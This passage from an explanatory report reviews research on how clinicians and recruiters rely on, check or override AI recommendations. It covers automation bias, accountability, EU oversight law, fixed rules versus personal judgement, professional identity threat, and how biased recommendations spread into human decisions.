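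The participants were about 25 years old on average, many were part-time students, and none was ill, so older patients with a serious diagnosis might react differently. The differences were modest, and in the first experiment the type of AI did not significantly affect whether people would follow the physician's advice.

Jurors, colleagues and patients all thought more highly of a physician who judged the case before consulting the AI. This gives clinicians a reason to work in that order, or at least to say they do, whether or not it makes their decisions more accurate.

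### When accountability improves checking

Accountability can reduce automation bias. *Check the box!* (2023) describes flight simulations in which Skitka and colleagues told some participants before the task that they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants, who could still change how they worked, checked the automated system more and made better decisions than the others.

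*Check the box!* cites earlier research in which people performed better when they were held responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were held responsible for how it turned out. People who must explain their method have to look at the evidence, while those judged only by the outcome can protect themselves by choosing the option that would bring them the least blame.

If a hospital investigates only the cancers its radiologists missed after dismissing an AI flag, they can avoid blame by recalling every flagged woman. The hospital could instead review a random sample of both accepted and dismissed flags and ask radiologists for their reasons in each case. A radiologist with a good reason for dismissing a flag would then have some protection even if she turned out to be wrong, and one who accepted every flag without checking would have to justify doing so. This is an inference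 from research outside medicine and hiring, and a hospital would need to test it.

### A warning and a legal reminder in hiring

*Check the box!* reports an experiment at the University of Graz on how to make people check AI recommendations about applicants. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played human resources professionals filling two jobs, head of marketing and manager of a psychosocial facility. For each job, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers made the dashboard overrate two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

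The researchers tested three countermeasures. Some participants read a warning that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Others read that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. A control group got neither message. The researchers also varied the display. Half the participants saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

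| | Control | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed subpages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Only the warning significantly increased checking, and only on some measures. The researchers compared time, clicks and page visits at several levels of the dashboard for both jobs, so a few differences could have arisen by chance. The separate ratings kept people on the overview page longer but did not make them open more of the detailed information.

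None of the countermeasures significantly improved the choices, but the control group already chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement. People who checked more chose better applicants, but careful people may both check more and judge better, so this doesn't prove that making someone check would help. The warning did make people think they had decided better, so an employer that relied on recruiters' own reports would conclude that it had worked.

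The responsibility notice failed even though participants who read it felt more responsible than the others. The researchers suggest that everyone may have expected to be assessed, as people usually do in experiments. The notice was also a weak form of accountability, because participants only had to answer some questions at the end and nobody could reward or punish them. It also gave them no reason to think the ratings were wrong, whereas the warning did, which raised the expected benefit of checking.

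### Shifting responsibility to the system

People who share a task with others often feel less responsible for it and put in less effort. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and *Check the box!* notes that it also occurs when people share a task with an automated system. A recruiter may read a resume less closely because he feels the software has already assessed it, even if he isn't thinking of blaming the software later.

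Blaming the software may not protect the radiologist much. Half of the mock jurors still sided against him when the AI had missed the bleed too. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers judged people who had followed advice from a person or an AI system. When the advice was to behave generously, observers assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser (37.5) than to an AI system (35.0). They did not punish people any less for following a person's advice than for following an AI's. The difference in responsibility was tiny, and the decisions did not involve medicine or hiring, but the result gives no sign that people can shift more blame onto software than onto a colleague.

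Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible for AI's mistakes. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. An older article on British and Irish law, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reported that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. If that is still true, a clinician can remain legally responsible for a decision despite feeling less responsible for it.

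### The legal duty of human oversight

European law is meant to keep people responsible for these decisions. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer can't meet this requirement by having a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking. *Check the box!* cites the legal view that overseers must actively assess the recommendation.

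The EU's AI Act classes software for selecting job applicants and many medical devices as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Employers and hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

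These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Graz experiment suggests that making overseers aware of automation bias will not be enough to improve their decisions. Students who read about their legal duty checked no more than the control group, and those who read about possible errors checked somewhat more but chose no better. Professionals may also not use their authority to override a system if they expect more blame for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly agreeing with it. In the chemotherapy case, German physicians were hardest on the colleague who had rejected the AI's standard advice, and courts ask physicians like them whether a colleague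 acted reasonably.

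## Why clinicians and recruiters defend their own discretion

Many clinicians and recruiters want the power to overrule software for its own sake, regardless of whether the law requires it or it protects them from blame. In psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people's basic psychological needs include autonomy (the sense of acting by one's own choice) and competence (the sense of being good at what one does).

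A recommendation can satisfy both needs. A recruiter with 300 applications may welcome software that picks out applicants without a required licence, because it leaves him more time for interviews. A junior doctor who suspects sepsis may feel more capable when the software flags it too. But if the hospital expects her to approve every recommendation, she signs for decisions she didn't make and has little chance to show her skill. The recruiter may also expect less credit for a successful hire if the software ranked that applicant first.

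Autonomy may also explain why participants in the hiring experiment by Langer, König and Busch were more satisfied when they chose an applicant before seeing the ranking. However, satisfaction does not show whether people use their discretion well. The evidence on that question is better in hiring, where psychologists have compared personal judgement with fixed rules since at least the 1940s.

### Fixed rules and personal judgement

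Employers usually have several pieces of information about each applicant. In mechanical combination, as Neumann et al. (2021) define it, they express this information as numbers and combine them using a rule that gives each an explicit weight. A simple rule would add up a test score, a grade and an interview rating. In holistic combination, recruiters weigh the same information in their heads. Mechanical combination doesn't require a computer, and it can include human judgements such as the interview rating.

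A recruiter who combines information in his head may weigh it differently for each applicant. In this invented example, Anna and Beth have scores out of 10.

| | Test | Grade | Interview | Equal weights | Recruiter's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 7 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Beth | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Anna beats Beth on all three measures, so she comes first under any rule that weights the measures the same way for both applicants. But the recruiter met them a week apart. Anna's hesitant interview stuck in his mind, so he gave it 60% of the weight and the other two scores 20% each. Beth's test score impressed him, so for her he gave that 60% instead. Each judgement could seem reasonable on its own, but the change in weights led him to rank Beth above Anna.

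In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared the two methods. The table shows the correlation between predictions and later outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Fixed rule | Personal judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
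| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Students' grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had information that the formulas left out, but the formulas still predicted better in 24 of the 25 samples. In the remaining sample, faculty members predicted the results of 38 students better than the formula did. Some formulas may have had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people whose results they predicted. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not predict better on any of the five.

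Neither method predicts job performance well. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the differences in performance, and a correlation of 0.28 for about 8%. A recruiter who follows a good rule will therefore see it fail often and may conclude that they could have done better.

Earlier research that Kuncel and colleagues describe helps explain why he probably couldn't. Researchers used experts' past judgements to work out how much weight each expert usually gave to each piece of information, then turned those weights into a formula. The formula predicted better than the expert it copied, and differed only in applying the expert's usual weights the same way every time. If experts had good reasons for varying their weights from case to case, the formulas should have predicted worse than the experts did.

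Recruiters have kept relying on judgement anyway. Highhouse calls this a "stubborn reliance on intuition and subjectivity" in the title of a paper that Decision Science News mentions. The needs for autonomy and competence may partly explain it, because a rule that makes the final choice takes over the part of the work that feels most like expertise. The poor feedback recruiters get probably contributes too.

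The studies in the meta-analysis date from 1943 to 2003 and used rules that combined information from sources such as ability tests, interviews and work exercises. They support rules that use relevant information. Software that rates resumes can apply the same weights to everyone, but if those weights don't reflect what matters for the job, it makes the same mistake with every applicant.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

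Most employers show recruiters a score and let them overrule it, which could in principle combine the advantages of a rule with those of a recruiter's judgment. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this arrangement in 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged hiring managers to consider the rating but did not require them to follow it.

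The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, even though the companies paid for several weeks of training. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, so managers made better choices with the test than with interviews and resumes alone. Among workers who had left, those rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

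To study how managers used their discretion, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. For example, a manager with ten green and five yellow applicants for four jobs might hire three greens and one yellow. She has made seven exceptions, one for each green she rejected. If she had hired four yellows, she would have made ten exceptions for each, or 40 in all, so her exception rate is 7/40, or 17.5%. The average in the study was 22%.

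Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see what a manager knew about an applicant, so they compared managers with one another. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar ratings. If managers had overruled the test only when they had useful extra information, those who did so more often should have ended up with better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

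In the companies that recorded hourly output, exceptions did not go with higher productivity, which is evidence against the idea that managers accepted shorter stays in return for better work. The lack of data on job offers is a more serious problem. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. An unattractive workplace could produce both more refusals and more resignations. The researchers compared managers at the same location to reduce this problem, but they did not assign discretion at random, so they could not rule it out.

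### What a recruiter may know that the software doesn't

The recruiter in the opening payroll example saw a job title he didn't recognise. A colleague who once worked in the same industry might know that people with that title run a whole department. If the software's rating of 58 didn't account for this, she has good reason to overrule it.

Recruiters describe tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down, as central to their work. For *Considerations on Human-AI Collaboration in Knowledge Work*, Ala-Luopa, Koivunen and colleagues interviewed 15 recruitment experts in Finland between December 2020 and February 2021. The experts expected AI to give them additional information, which they would evaluate using this knowledge. They said they knew which organisations were similar, what job titles meant, and how salaries and regions differed. Several also thought their familiarity with the local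 culture helped them judge whether an applicant would fit in. That claim is harder to check than the meaning of a job title, and many of the experts acknowledged that hidden biases affect such decisions.

A clinician may also have information the system lacks. Software might raise a sepsis alarm because a patient's heart rate has jumped, while the nurse knows that he has just climbed the stairs with a physiotherapist. The meta-analysis doesn't show that people should ignore facts like these.

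But permission to use private information also lets people act on hunches, and a few bad overrides can cancel out the good ones. Suppose software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 80 right. In five of the 20 wrong cases, a recruiter knows a decisive fact and correctly overrules the software. If he follows it in the other 95, he gets 85 right. But if he also overrules 19 of those 95 on hunches that are no better than chance, he will correct about three mistakes and turn about 16 right answers into wrong ones, because only 15 of the 95 were wrong to begin with. He finishes with about 72 right, fewer than the software alone. More than about seven such hunches would wipe out the gain from his five good overrides.

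This could explain why the managers in the hiring study did worse when they overruled the test more often, even though they had useful knowledge. It also suggests limiting discretion rather than removing it. Hoffman and colleagues mention capping the number of exceptions a manager may make. A manager allowed only a few would have a reason to save them for the cases she knows most about.

Another option is to give recruiters control over the rule itself. Kuncel and colleagues point out that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it, and they suggest letting experts set the weights, preferably several experts together. A recruiter could decide before seeing any applications that the interview should count for 40%, conduct and rate the interviews himself, and let the formula calculate the totals. He would keep much of his influence, but he couldn't weight the interview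 differently for Anna than for Beth. People are readier to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output slightly. Setting the weights in advance might meet the same wish for control with less risk, but people may find it less satisfying than changing the result for an applicant they have met.

### Professional identity threat in medicine

In medicine, researchers have paid more attention to how a system affects clinicians' professional identity. Professional identity threat is the perception that a system endangers one's expertise, autonomy or standing. A good system can cause it as easily as a bad one, because a doctor has more reason to wonder what her expertise is for if the software is usually right.

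In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system's design affects this feeling. Their 292 participants in Germany read about an invented system that warned of a patient's high risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours. The researchers varied whether the system showed the patient data behind its estimate or gave no explanation, whether it listed specific preventive steps or only called for prevention in general, and whether it asked for a signature to acknowledge the risk and confirm the planned measures. Participants then rated their trust in the system and how much they agreed with statements about it, for example that it reduced their control over clinical decisions.

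Explanations raised trust by about half a point on a five-point scale. Ackerhans and colleagues also report that explanations directly increased identity threat, but slightly reduced it by raising trust. The evidence for the direct increase is weak. The estimated increase was 0.35 points in their main model (p = 0.02), but only 0.14 points in a simpler analysis that left out the other two features (p = 0.12), and that smaller increase could be due to chance. Overall, participants felt about equally threatened with and without an explanation.

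Requiring a signature had a clearer effect, making participants feel more threatened by 0.34 points in the main model, although the simple correlation implies a difference of only about 0.17. Signing may have made them feel that their job was to approve the software's output. Specific treatment steps increased trust, and the researchers found no effect on threat, though they had expected one because such steps leave less for the doctor to decide.

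Participants felt little threat throughout, averaging 1.9 out of 5. However, they were reading about an imaginary system, and 278 of them were medical students. A clinician who has signed for a hundred alarms on a night shift might feel more threatened by such a system, or might no longer notice it.

Students may not be a good guide to how qualified doctors feel. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions Among Medical Students* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany. The students felt more threatened by AI than the clinicians did, by about half a point on a five-point scale, although the two groups had almost identical expectations of what AI would do for medical practice. Experienced doctors may feel more secure in their own competence, or may expect to retire before AI changes their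 work much. The survey results don't establish which explanation is right.

People who expected AI to improve diagnosis and follow-up care did not feel significantly less threatened by it. A hospital that tries to win over reluctant doctors with evidence of AI's accuracy may therefore not make them feel less threatened. The average threat score of 3.1 probably overstates how threatened respondents felt, because the statement they agreed with most was that doctors would need to keep updating their skills because of AI. A doctor could believe that without feeling threatened.

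In a separate part of the study, 68 clinicians each read one of three cases in which an AI system advised on intensive care, emergency triage or cancer treatment. In all three cases, they agreed more that explanation should come before trust (3.6 to 4.0 out of 5) than that trust should come before explanation (2.4 to 2.7). These clinicians said they wanted to understand advice before acting on it, but the study did not test whether they would reject advice they didn't understand.

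A third study, *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption* (Pye, Hazell and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 201 psychologists, therapists and trainees in Britain's National Health Service about generative AI. Their work depends on empathy and on making sense of a client's difficulties, which many people regard as distinctly human abilities. Participants who saw AI as a threat to their professional capabilities or their sense of self were less inclined to use it, even if they had access and permission.

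The connection between threat and intention to use AI was small. Participants' ratings of AI's usefulness and ease of use, together with the views of colleagues, explained 78.3% of the variation in intention, and adding either kind of threat raised this to 78.7%. Perceived usefulness was by far the strongest predictor. When Pye and colleagues included both kinds of threat at once, neither was reliably associated with intention, probably because the two overlap so much.

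Identity figured more prominently in participants' own explanations. Of the 146 who gave reasons for not using AI in clinical work, 70 mentioned ethical concerns such as confidentiality, 36 mentioned threats to their professional identity, and 36 mentioned a lack of trust. Some said that using AI would feel like cheating, and one said the result "would not feel like my authentic voice or my own work". Others feared losing their skills, which the researchers counted as identity threat, but this fear may also be a sensible judgement about the drawbacks of using AI. The same may be true of the worry that colleagues will think less of a clinician who uses it.

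None of the three studies observed anyone accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The two German studies measured feelings and opinions. Pye and colleagues measured intentions and asked how often people used AI, but they collected all their data at one time, so people may have felt less threatened because they already used it. Declining to open ChatGPT is also different from overruling a sepsis alarm. A doctor who feels threatened might override the alarm more often, or she might resent it but follow it because her patient could die.

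### Telling a justified override from an unjustified one

A single outcome reveals little about whether an override was justified, because luck also affects the result. A series of overrides provides better evidence. For yes-or-no decisions in which both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases they override.

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment whose software was 85% accurate fell short of this. Only about 31% of the recommendations they overruled were wrong. That is about twice the software's overall error rate, so the recruiters had some ability to spot mistakes, but they overruled far more often than that ability justified.

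The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues were less discerning. When only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, the dermatologists usually kept their own verdict, and 28% of the verdicts they kept were right. If they had chosen at random which verdicts to keep, about 29% would have been right, so there is no sign that they knew when to trust themselves.

Hospitals and employers could make similar calculations if they recorded each override and followed up the outcome. An employer with several vacancies could sometimes hire both the recruiter's choice and the applicant the recruiter would have passed over, and compare them a year later. When a doctor overrides a low-risk rating and the treated patient recovers, the hospital can't be sure the doctor was right, because the patient might have recovered without treatment. Independent reviewers could examine a sample of such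 cases without knowing the doctor's decision or the software's rating.

It would also help to ask people for a reason when they override the software. A reason like "That job title means she ran the department" gives a fact that the software may have missed and someone else can check. A colleague can't check "I didn't warm to her", and the research on experts' inconsistent weighting suggests that such overrides usually make predictions worse. Some experts do notice things they can't put into words, and a rule that accepted only stated facts would lose those insights. For a trial period, the employer could let them override the software without giving a reason and count how often they were right.

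## What happens when the recommendation is biased against a group

Counting how often overrides turn out to be right would not show whether most mistakes, by the software or the recruiter, hurt the same group of people. A recommendation is biased against a group if it rates members of that group lower than equally suitable people from another. Software can pick up this bias from the past decisions or texts it learns from. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which software that matches resumes to jobs favoured names associated with White people in 85% of comparisons.

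### Correcting, copying and following selectively

Suppose five people apply for a software developer job, and the recruiter can interview three. The software that rates them takes ten points off every woman's rating. The second column gives the rating each applicant deserves, which the recruiter can't see.

| Applicant | Deserved rating | Software's rating | Recruiter corrects the bias | Recruiter copies it | Recruiter follows selectively |
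|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90 | 80 | Interview | Interview | – |
| David | 84 | 84 | Interview | Interview | Interview |
| Elena | 80 | 70 | Interview | – | – |
| Frank | 76 | 76 | – | Interview | Interview |
| Henry | 72 | 72 | – | – | Interview |

The first recruiter reads the resumes closely and interviews the best three applicants. The second interviews the top three on the software's list, so Elena loses her place to Frank. The third believes that women make weaker developers. He accepts Elena's score of 70 because it fits that belief, but he dismisses Carla's 80 as a fluke and gives her place to Henry, the weakest of the five.

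Researchers call the third response selective adherence, or following advice only when it fits an existing stereotype. It is a form of confirmation bias in which people favor advice that matches a stereotype rather than their first opinion about the case. In this example, it does more harm than copying the advice. Fair software wouldn't help, because a recruiter who dismissed every high rating for a woman would still interview the same three men.

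### Lay people who copied a racial preference

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 528 Americans recruited online. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men to interview for a job that was either well paid, such as construction manager, or badly paid, such as housekeeper. Two of the men were White, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, but the fifth plainly lacked the qualifications, so a participant who avoided him had to choose more men from one pair than from the other.

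Participants had no AI recommendations in the first round. In the other rounds, a simulated system recommended one man from each group, showed a moderate racial preference, or recommended both men from one group and neither from the other. The researchers took the moderate preference for White applicants from tests of three real language models and reversed it for some participants. The table shows how often participants chose more White than non-White applicants.

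| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate preference for White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate preference for non-White applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White applicants | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI, but adopted the system's preference when it had one. When the system was moderately biased, they favoured White applicants about as often as it did. They followed the AI up to 90% of the time when its bias was severe, although *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports this figure for moderately biased AI.

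The design made it easy to copy the recommendation, because the four qualified men were equally good and using it to choose between them did not make the shortlist worse. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would also pass over someone who was clearly better. Each participant also saw only one moderately and one severely biased round, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Participants were not always careful, and the researchers excluded the 15% of original rounds in which someone picked the unqualified man.

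Participants showed little sign of selective adherence, since they followed the system whether it favoured White or non-White men for the well-paid jobs. An exploratory analysis even suggests the opposite pattern among participants who called the recommendations unimportant. They changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. They may have recognised the familiar prejudice and discounted it. Wilson and colleagues cite a German study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on biased recommendations when they noticed the bias.

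Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw any resumes, and the others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, "White" and "high status" share a key. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first raised the preference for Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores did not predict their choices. The effect of taking the test first depended on the status of the job, not on what the system recommended, so there is no good evidence that the test helps people resist biased advice in particular.

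### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory system

In a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for a job or a loan (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they hired had done more sums, or if the borrower they chose had repaid more.

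Each professional first stated which characteristics mattered to them, then chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others had either a "generic" system that used gender and nationality to predict performance or a "fair" one that ignored both. Those with the generic system read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Human oversight did not remove the discrimination. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic system, which strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, they favoured men instead of women and still favoured Germans. With the fair system, they showed no gender preference but still favoured Germans. Despite the warning, they were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

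They didn't follow either of them closely. Even when the system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a weak influence can still determine which of two groups is favored when the person's own preference is also weak. This explains why the Commission's two summaries of the study seem to conflict. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

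Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. Their analysis doesn't support selective adherence, which would mean that the system influenced those professionals more than others. Professionals' stated preferences affected their choices by the same amount with either system as without one. People who share a system's preferences will agree with it more often even if it influences everyone equally. Suppose one manager would choose the man in 60% of pairs and another in 40%, and a system that recommends the man raises both figures by 10 percentage points. The first manager now agrees with the system 70% of the time and the second 50%.

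The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and said they would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right. The experiment created a similar conflict, because a manager who resisted the system for the sake of fairness could expect to earn less. Most participants would have earned more by always following their assigned system, even when it was discriminatory.

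### Danish recruiters and their AI

On a real recruitment platform, people produced fairer candidate lists than the AI did. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 27 months of searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there search more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 20 people per job. Since 2023, an AI system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. To measure fairness, the researchers divided the share of available women who reached a list by the share of available men who did. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and 0.8 means that if equal numbers of women and men were available, 80 women reached the list for every 100 men.

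| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the AI's list | 0.85 |
| – those they took from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| – those they then found by searching | 0.88 |

Recruiters who chose from the AI's list partly corrected its bias, although the platform hid candidates' names, photos and gender. They could have guessed some candidates' gender from other details, but they could also have reduced the bias without noticing it. A recruiter who looks for somewhat different qualities than the software does will choose some of the women it ranked too low. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software may have learned its bias from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

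Kaya and Bogers also conclude that humans and AI together are fairer than either alone. The evidence for this is weaker, because recruiters chose when to look at the AI's list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters looked, and the averages imply about 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. Looking at a list can't change what is on it, so the two sets of jobs must have differed from the start. That difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 that separates the two groups of recruiters. Manual search was still fairer than the AI for the jobs where recruiters didn't look, with a ratio of 0.81 against about 0.68.

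The ratio is a limited measure of fairness because it compares the people on a list with everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job. A month with many vacancies for electricians would therefore lower the ratio. But when the researchers looked at 87 job categories separately, recruiters contacted women less often than men in 85% of them. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired.

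### When AI scores closed a gender gap

A field experiment in the technology industry had the opposite result. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job and asked professionals from the industry to assess the applications. The researchers randomly decided whether assessors saw the applicants' names and whether they saw scores from a commercial AI recruitment tool.

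Without the scores, assessors rated women substantially lower than men when they saw names but equally when names were hidden, so they were reacting to gender and not to the quality of the applications. With the scores, the gap disappeared even when names were visible. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites another field study, by Pisanelli, in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with recruiters who read the resumes themselves.

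The Danish and technology results are compatible, because advice pulls a person's judgement towards the software's, whichever of the two is fairer. If w is the weight of advice, then

final gap = (1 − w) × person's gap + w × software's gap

Suppose an assessor rates women 10 points lower than equally good men, and the software rates both equally. If she gives the software's score a weight of 0.4, the gap in her final ratings shrinks to 6 points. If instead she rated both equally and the software rated women 10 points lower, her final ratings would have a gap of 4 points. A person who reviews biased recommendations therefore reduces the bias if her own is smaller, but she removes it only if she ignores the software or is biased in the opposite direction.

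In the technology experiment, the gap closed completely, which is more than this formula predicts if the tool rated men and women equally. The tool may have scored women higher than men. Assessors may also have relied on a stereotype because they had little else to judge ability by, and dropped it when they got a score. Avery and colleagues calculate that using the tool would reduce diversity only if it were substantially biased against women. That calculation applies to an industry where assessors were already biased. In the resume experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people had no significant bias for the AI to correct, so a biased system could only make their decisions more biased.

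### Instructing and describing

In medicine, explanations did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased diagnostic models. The wording of the advice may matter more. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to choose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as White or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

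One group worked without AI. The others had advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as an instruction, such as to call for police help. Others received it as a description: the model flagged the call for risk of violence, or showed no flag if it would have suggested medical help.

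The table gives odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for an African-American man than for a White one, or for a Muslim man than for one whose religion the summary didn't mention.

| | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
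| Others, African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the odds ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 40% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 51% of African-American men in the same situation. Clinical training gave little protection against biased instructions.

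The two kinds of advice carried the same information, since participants were supposed to call the police exactly when they expected violence. But participants could follow an instruction without going back to the summary. Those given a description still had to decide whether the man seemed dangerous, and the summary was the obvious place to look. Adam and colleagues similarly suggest that descriptions left people room to use their own judgement. The amount of advice may have mattered too, because participants with instructions got one for every call, while the others saw a flag only on some.

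Descriptions probably work by weakening all advice, good or bad. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, while a descriptive flag raised them by a little over half. The researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people lost. It is also uncertain whether descriptions remove the bias entirely. For clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes an effect as large as that of the biased instruction.

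Adam and colleagues also acknowledge that the summaries stated race and religion openly, which may have put participants on guard against their own bias. People might show more of that bias if they had only a name or a voice to go by. The resume experiment may have the same limit, since some applicants belonged to groups such as a Black student union.

A hiring system could also describe the candidate instead of telling the recruiter what to do, for example by reporting "no project management certificate found" rather than "reject". As with explanations, this helps only if the recruiter can check the statement. A vague description such as "low leadership potential" could be just as biased as an instruction.

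### When human review corrects a bias

Reviewers can correct a biased system only if their own judgement is fairer than the system's and they use it. The participants in the resume experiment had fairer judgement than the AI, but they were choosing between equally good applicants, with little time and no reason to disagree with it. The Danish recruiters met both conditions to some extent. They could skip the list, search for themselves and apply their own criteria. The Italian and German professionals often used their own judgement, but it included preferences about gender and nationality, so overriding the system could reduce one bias and add another.

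Reviewers also need to believe that their employer wants them to correct the bias. The professionals who put company interests first would be unlikely to challenge a system the company had bought and told them to use, unless the company made fairness part of the job.

Even a fair and willing reviewer may not be able to see the bias in individual cases. Suppose software recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally good women. A recruiter who sees its recommendations for 20 men and 20 women has nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing at least as many women recommended as men. With 2,000 of each, the difference would be unmistakable. The employer has records of that many cases and the recruiter doesn't, so the employer is better able to look for bias, both in the software's recommendations and in the decisions its recruiters make after seeing them.

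## What regular use does to professional skill

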